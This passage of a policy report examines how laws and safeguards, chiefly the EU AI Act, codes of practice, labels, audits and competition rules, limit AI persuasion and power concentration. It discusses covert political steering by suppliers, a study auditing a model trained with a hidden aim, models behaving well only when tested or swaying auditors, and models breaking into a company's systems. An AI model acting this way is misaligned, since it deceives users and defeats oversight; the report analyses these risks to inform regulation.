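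Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to prove more than concentrated control of the channels, whoever holds that control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how much influence people have now from their chance of ever regaining it. People under a harsh regime may have almost no influence and still have a good chance of recovering it within a generation. Even a very long period without recovery does not prove that recovery is impossible.

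The same paper describes how, even without a coup or a disaster, people could lose every realistic way to regain control. Institutions would hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until people held formal authority but could no longer change anything important. Elections might continue throughout. Hadshar thinks journalists and courts may be more important checks than the public as a whole, and asks how reporters and the US Supreme Court will get their information in 10 or 20 years. If they get it from AI systems that the most powerful actor controls, they may not notice that anything needs correcting.

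## Which laws and safeguards limit this influence, and what do they leave open?

Existing laws mostly target deception and serious harm, so they don't restrict persuasion that is open and truthful. Even the European Union's rules, which are among the strictest, probably allow a chatbot to argue for only one side as long as everything it says is true. The largest gap concerns the companies that supply AI systems, because few rules stop them from slanting their own products and outsiders are unlikely to detect it when they do.

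Some measures restrict the message. Others put duties on the supplier, keep the market open to rivals, or help the audience and independent researchers see what is happening.

### Restricting the message

#### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in a seriously harmful way. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. A 2026 amendment known as the Omnibus kept the existing bans and added new ones, as the law firm Heuking (2026) explains.

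The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* points out, but they show how the Commission reads the law. One test of how much the ban covers is a hypothetical chatbot that a political party runs to discuss a proposed wealth tax. The chatbot tells voters only true things, all of which count against the tax.

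The first condition is that someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system, which the party clearly does. The ban covers suppliers and campaigners, and open-weight models are not exempt.

The second condition is that the technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The party's chatbot states nothing false, but the European Commission notes that under EU consumer law even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. The Commission also gives "misdirection", drawing attention to some content so that people miss the rest, as an example of a subliminal technique. A lawyer could argue that the chatbot does this by leaving out every point in favour of the tax. That argument is weak if the chatbot says whose side it is on, because the Commission treats influence that is accurate and open about its aims as lawful persuasion. It is stronger if the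 chatbot is presented as a neutral adviser.

The third condition is that the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. AI systems certainly change some minds, but it is less clear whether the party's chatbot impairs anyone's judgement. The Commission says that an informed decision requires knowing the risks and benefits of each option, and the chatbot describes only one side. But voters still learn true facts from it, and can easily find the other side's case.

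Finally, the distorted decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and says that wider harm to society may compound these. A voter who turns against a tax has suffered none of them. The effect on individuals must also be material and significant, and the Commission says brief, reversible effects may count for less. The party's chatbot therefore almost certainly falls outside the ban, and might well do so even if it lied.

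| Chatbot | Banned technique? | Distorted decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party chatbot that openly argues one side with true claims | Probably not | Arguable | No |
| General assistant with a secret political aim | Probably | Doubtful, since the measured effect is small | No |
| Bookshop assistant that hides which books are sponsored | Probably | Probably | No |
| Financial adviser that tricks people into ruinous investments | Yes | Yes | Yes |

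Only the last of these is clearly illegal under Article 5. Consumer law can still apply to the bookshop because it does not require significant harm, but it covers purchases, not votes.

The harm condition matters most for the concentration of power. A shift of a quarter of a point across a whole electorate could decide a close vote without seriously harming any single voter. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that slight harm to each person may add up to large harm to society. They also note that researchers can't ethically inflict real harm on participants. Experiments before a product's release can therefore hardly establish that the harm condition is met, and regulators may have to wait until people have been harmed.

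The ban is stricter about intent. The FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody meant to manipulate anyone, so a supplier can't excuse a chatbot by showing that it learned manipulative techniques in training. But a supplier that has taken proper precautions has a defence if the manipulation was incidental.

#### Rules for elections

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems fit campaign chatbots better. They cover systems that are intended to influence how people vote and that voters deal with directly, and they require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. But the Omnibus has postponed these rules until 2 December 2027, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). France will elect its next president before then. The rules also would not cover a general-purpose assistant unless its supplier intended it to influence votes, which a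 supplier with a hidden aim is unlikely to admit.

Since October 2025, EU rules have required advertisers to label political advertisements, name the sponsor and disclose how they chose their targets, including any use of AI. Online, advertisers may target people only with data those people have provided and explicitly agreed to share for political advertising, and may not profile them by sensitive traits such as ethnicity. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising in the three months before an election.

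Google and Meta responded by stopping political advertising in the EU. This makes it harder for a rich campaign to buy attention, the scarcest resource in AI persuasion. It may also entrench parties that already have millions of followers or email addresses, since a newcomer can no longer pay to reach the same people. The limits on personal data probably matter less for persuasion, because tailoring arguments to individuals makes them only slightly more persuasive.

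The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. It bans "dark patterns", which are designs that trick or pressure users into choices they did not intend. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly EU users must also assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including to elections, but only once the European Commission has formally designated them. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in 2025, which is above the threshold, but a chatbot's ordinary conversations are hard to classify under a law written for platforms and search engines.

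#### Labels

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are AI, and deepfakes have had to carry a clear label (Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)). Publishers must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. Campaigns can easily use that exception by having an employee approve each text. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that a further duty, to mark AI output in a form that software can detect, took effect for older systems on 2 December.

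Labels do not seem to make AI messages less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved, how accurate people found the message, or whether they would share it.

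This fits the evidence on shopping, where "Sponsored" labels did not significantly change what people chose. It also makes sense if AI systems persuade mainly through facts, since a fact about college sport is equally relevant whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Labels could still reduce the number of people a chatbot influences, because someone who learns at the outset that a "volunteer" is a machine may not reply. Gallegos and colleagues could not test this because their participants had to read the message. Requiring labels also makes covert operations illegal, though Russian military intelligence is unlikely to comply. A label that told people who is paying for the chatbot and what that client wants would be more useful than one that only told them they were talking to a machine.

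#### A speed limit

A legislature could restrict this influence more directly by requiring political chatbots to write at roughly human speed and length. When Hackenburg and colleagues imposed those limits on AI systems in the expert study, the systems' effect on opinion fell by 4.2 points, although the conversations lasted just as many turns.

Such a rule would be easy to check from transcripts, without anyone having to judge opinions. But even the slowed systems were as persuasive as coached champion debaters, and they could still talk to a million people at once. The rule would also prevent voters from getting a long answer when they want one. Because the slowed systems made fewer claims, the rule might leave people less informed as well as less persuaded.

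#### American law

The United States has no general ban on manipulation by AI. Since 2019, California has prohibited passing a bot off as human online to sell people something or influence their vote. The law allows bots that are disclosed as bots, so it would not have stopped the chatbots that texted voters in 2026 if the messages said they came from a bot.

More than half of US states had laws on election deepfakes by the end of 2025, but these laws are vulnerable to legal challenges. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws. The judge found that one violated free speech by banning deceptive election deepfakes. The other, which would have required large platforms to remove or label such material, conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

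California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks by deaths, injuries and property damage, so the risk of a model swaying an election would not count.

In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that automated calls with AI-generated voices need the recipient's consent, but the ruling doesn't cover typed conversations. Congress has passed no law aimed at AI persuasion, and bills on advanced AI remain proposals. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which makes their future even less certain.

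### Putting duties on suppliers

#### The EU's code of practice

Suppliers of the most powerful models have separate duties under the AI Act, and a voluntary code describes how to meet them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with three others: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a supplier estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards until it is.

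The code's definition of manipulation is much broader than Article 5's. It covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting", aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, and does not require significant harm to any individual. A truthful but one-sided chatbot or slanted advice to ministers could therefore fall within it. The code mentions the concentration of power only as an example of a risk that suppliers should consider when they draw up their own lists.

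The code requires suppliers to push a model in testing at least as hard as a realistic misuser would, which can include training it further. Evaluators should have access to a version with the fewest safeguards and to information such as the system prompt. Suppliers must also bring in independent evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already judged safe.

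That last exception could let persuasive models through. To use it, a supplier must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on quick standard tests. But quick tests seldom measure a model's effect on people. Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute says that most evaluations of influence check whether a model refuses requests, or have it talk to a simulated user. Gausen considers randomised trials with real people the gold standard, but they are much more expensive. Models of similar size can also differ in persuasiveness, as two releases of GPT-4o did, and a general test of ability might easily miss the difference.

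The code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. That may be enough to measure the effect of a single conversation, but not to find out how much of that effect lasts or how months of daily use would affect people.

Signatories are still working out what to test for. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where their taskforce discussed how to define realistic manipulation scenarios. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) argues that EU rules should name concrete threats to elections, such as personalised messages that discourage people from voting. Without such a list, each supplier can choose the scenarios in which its model looks safest.

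The code also does not cover smaller models. The law presumes that a model needs these safeguards if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. In the *Levers* study, extra training made a model that runs on a laptop as persuasive as an older commercial one. A campaigner could train a similar model and stay far below the threshold.

#### Who checks

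The Commission's AI Office supervises the suppliers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines, as Gao describes. It can also keep a model off the European market. Its fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Violations of the Article 5 bans carry fines of up to 7% or €35 million. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million under the first limit and €1.4 billion under the second.

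It is uncertain whether the AI Office can use these powers well. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies from America to China. These staff also have to watch for cyberattacks and biological weapons. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a corporate blog post.

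National authorities share responsibility for the Article 5 bans, and many have been slow to prepare. Gao notes that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point.

The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may be the most useful tool against a supplier with a secret aim. Someone has to write any hidden instructions, and that person's colleagues may notice long before an inspector does.

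#### What companies promise

In 2023, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four dangers that could stop the company from releasing a model. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025, saying it would handle the problem through other measures, such as banning the use of its tools for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. These measures restrain OpenAI's customers but would not delay the release of an overly persuasive model. The EU code partly fills this gap, because OpenAI signed it and must therefore still assess manipulation. In July 2026 the company explained how its safety work follows the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

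Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. A model would reach the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold, although the model changed many people's investment choices in the tests by Akbulut and colleagues. The threshold must therefore be well above anything a small experiment with fictitious funds can show.

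Until September 2025, Anthropic banned all campaign and lobbying content. Its rules on politics now ban only uses that deceive voters, disrupt elections or target voters individually. In November 2025 it published a test of even-handedness that gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides and compares the quality of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anyone can run the test to check these results. But a high score shows only that a model treats both sides alike under ordinary instructions. A campaigner can still use a system prompt to make the same model argue for one side.

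Except where the EU's new powers apply, companies mostly check their own compliance. In September 2026, American firms went a little further and signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Companies can also easily withdraw their promises, as OpenAI did when it stopped treating persuasion as a reason to hold back a model, which required no outside permission.

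#### Published prompts and outside audits

A company that publishes its system prompts lets everyone see when it adds a political instruction. xAI began doing this after Grok's sudden remarks about South Africa. Publication works best against crude interference, since an owner who wants to push his own opinions would have to do it in public or lie. However, outsiders can't easily confirm that the published prompt is the one in use, and a prompt doesn't show what was done in post-training. Researchers who tested Grok on the 2026 midterms noticed extra instructions hidden from users.

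In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it through an audit. The three teams with access to the model's files and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model as an ordinary customer would, failed. The test involved only one model and four teams, but it suggests that auditors need access that companies rarely give to outsiders. The EU's AI Office can now demand such access.

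Political steering may be easier to find than an arbitrary hidden aim, because it has to show up in the answers. How easily depends on how often the assistant does it. If a share q of conversations contains steering, and an auditor reads n conversations chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one example is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In the eight-week experiment with covert steering, the chosen subject came up in about 3.4% of conversations. At that rate, an auditor who read 100 transcripts would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one example. If a supplier steered only one conversation in a thousand, the chance would fall to 10%, and the auditor would need to read about 3,000 transcripts to raise it to 95%. The auditor would also have to recognise one slanted sentence as deliberate. Asking pointed questions about likely subjects is quicker, but the auditor has to guess the subject.

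A supplier could also make its model behave well whenever it appears to be under test. The European Commission gives this as an example of a deceptive technique that Article 5 may prohibit. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a persuasive AI system might also influence the judgement of its auditors.

Regulators are still developing methods for auditing chatbots. Badouard (2026) writes in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* that French and European authorities are recruiting data specialists to design the audits. The first round of the French presidential election is due on 18 April 2027.

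### Keeping the market open

Competition limits a supplier's influence because users can leave and because rival assistants may contradict a slanted one. This works only if rivals can reach people. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini chatbot, in a case about its search monopoly. That December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp. Both orders stopped a company from using one popular product to control which assistant people talk to, though neither case was about persuasion.

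Users also need to be able to take their history with them. An assistant that has stored details of someone's work, family and habits is hard to replace, and attachment to it makes leaving harder. EU data protection law gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided and move it to another company. This right covers what a user typed, but probably not what the assistant inferred, which may be more valuable. Interoperability rules could go further and require assistants to exchange what they have stored about a user in a common format. However, any company a user tried out would then receive years of intimate information.

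Competition between suppliers has limits as a safeguard. It does little to reduce the advantage of rich campaigners, who can rent the best model from whichever supplier offers it. It also doesn't help when most models lean the same way, as models from eight companies did in the Stanford research. Competing suppliers may even flatter their users more to keep them.

Governments could also offer an assistant that doesn't depend on profit. In 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, a language model whose files, training data and methods are all open to inspection. A public model gives people an alternative if every commercial assistant becomes untrustworthy. However, a government that ran its citizens' main assistant would have the same power as a company that did, and would also control the police and tax inspectors. Apertus avoids much of this danger because anyone can copy it and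 run it independently.

### Helping the audience and researchers

People can run an open-weight model on their own computer and write the system prompt themselves. This protects them from a supplier's hidden instructions and from sudden changes, but not from any bias the model acquired in training. Few people will take the trouble, and the models that fit on a laptop are weaker than the best commercial ones.

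An assistant that works for the user could also check what other AI systems tell them. It may be able to verify claims as fast as a chatbot makes them, and it could supply the arguments that a one-sided chatbot leaves out. This would address the AI systems' main advantage, their speed, without limiting what anyone may say. No experiment described in this report has tested whether people would listen to such a checker. If most people used the same one, its supplier would gain the influence that the checker was meant to limit.

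Independent researchers need data more than software, because only the companies have enough records to detect effects as small as that of Facebook's voting notice. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act to study risks to society. This data could reveal effects too small for any outside experiment to find. The right to request it covers chatbots only where the European Commission has designated them. Because private conversations are much more sensitive than public posts, researchers may have to work inside the company's systems, where they depend on its cooperation.

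### Objections to regulation

#### Free speech

Many restrictions on AI persuasion would also restrict the speech of people who use it. A party that uses a chatbot to explain its tax policy is engaging in politics, and voters have an interest in hearing the explanation. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that the government may not limit some people's political speech to increase the relative influence of others. A law to stop rich campaigns from out-persuading poor ones would have that purpose. Disclosure rules are more likely to survive a court challenge, since the same judgment upheld requirements to report campaign donations.

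Suppliers may have free speech rights as well. In 2024 the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about what to show in its feed can be protected expression. Courts have not settled whether the same applies to a chatbot's answers. If it does, an American company could openly build a partisan assistant, much as a newspaper can endorse a candidate. The comparison is weaker for covert steering, because newspaper readers can see the editorial and know who published it.

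#### Separating persuasion from manipulation

A ban needs a clear boundary, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The European Commission relies on three criteria, openness, accuracy and respect for people's autonomy, but a conversation can meet some of them and not others. An AI system may give accurate facts for a hidden purpose, or be open about its purpose and get a third of its facts wrong. The Commission says that the Article 5 bans should be interpreted narrowly, because violations of them interfere most with other people's freedom and bring the highest fines. A narrow reading protects speech but leaves most political persuasion outside the bans.

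Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A regulator who counted these techniques in transcripts and punished their use might therefore stop clumsy campaigns but miss effective ones that used few of them.

#### Handing the power to governments

A government that can order a company to make its chatbot less manipulative can also decide what counts as manipulation. China's rules work through registration, testing and orders to suppliers, and the EU's AI Office has some of the same tools. Their purposes differ greatly, and European companies can challenge decisions in court. But the AI Office is part of the European Commission, a political executive rather than an independent regulator, and a future Commission might be less scrupulous. The American government's pressure on Anthropic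 shows that a democratic state can quickly punish a supplier, whatever the courts decide later.

The AI Act also places weaker limits on governments than on companies, even though governments have more power to coerce people. It does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. Each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €1.5 million for an EU institution, compared with at least €35 million for a company.

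These objections are reasons to prefer measures that make hidden influence harder without requiring an official to judge opinions, such as publishing prompts, letting users move their data, opening records to researchers and blocking exclusive deals. These measures are slower than a ban and depend on someone paying attention. Bans remain useful against clear harms such as fraud.

The table rates how far each measure would block the three main routes by which AI persuasion could concentrate power. The ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has measured the effect of most of these measures.

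| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Richer campaigners get better AI | Suppliers steer their users | Governments control what chatbots say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | In force | Only where it causes serious harm | Only where it causes serious harm | Hardly, as public bodies may escape fines |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, backed by enforceable law | Partly, for the largest models | Weakly, as suppliers assess themselves | No |
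| EU political advertising rules | In force | Partly, by limiting bought reach | Hardly | Partly, against foreign sponsors |
| Labels on AI content | In force in the EU | Hardly | No | Partly, against fake accounts |
| Speed limit for political chatbots | Idea only | Partly | Partly, if it covers all assistants | No |
| Companies' own rules | Voluntary | Partly, until the company changes them | No | No |
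| Published prompts and outside audits | Mostly voluntary, though the EU can demand access | No | Yes, if auditors see inside the model | Partly, by exposing ordered changes |
| Competition and portable data | Some court orders and EU rights | No | Partly | Partly, as many suppliers are harder to control |
| Assistants that users run themselves | Available, but few people use them | Possibly, by checking claims | Yes, for those who use them | Largely, for those who use them |
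| Data access for researchers | In force for the largest platforms in the EU | Hardly | Partly, by revealing small effects | Partly |
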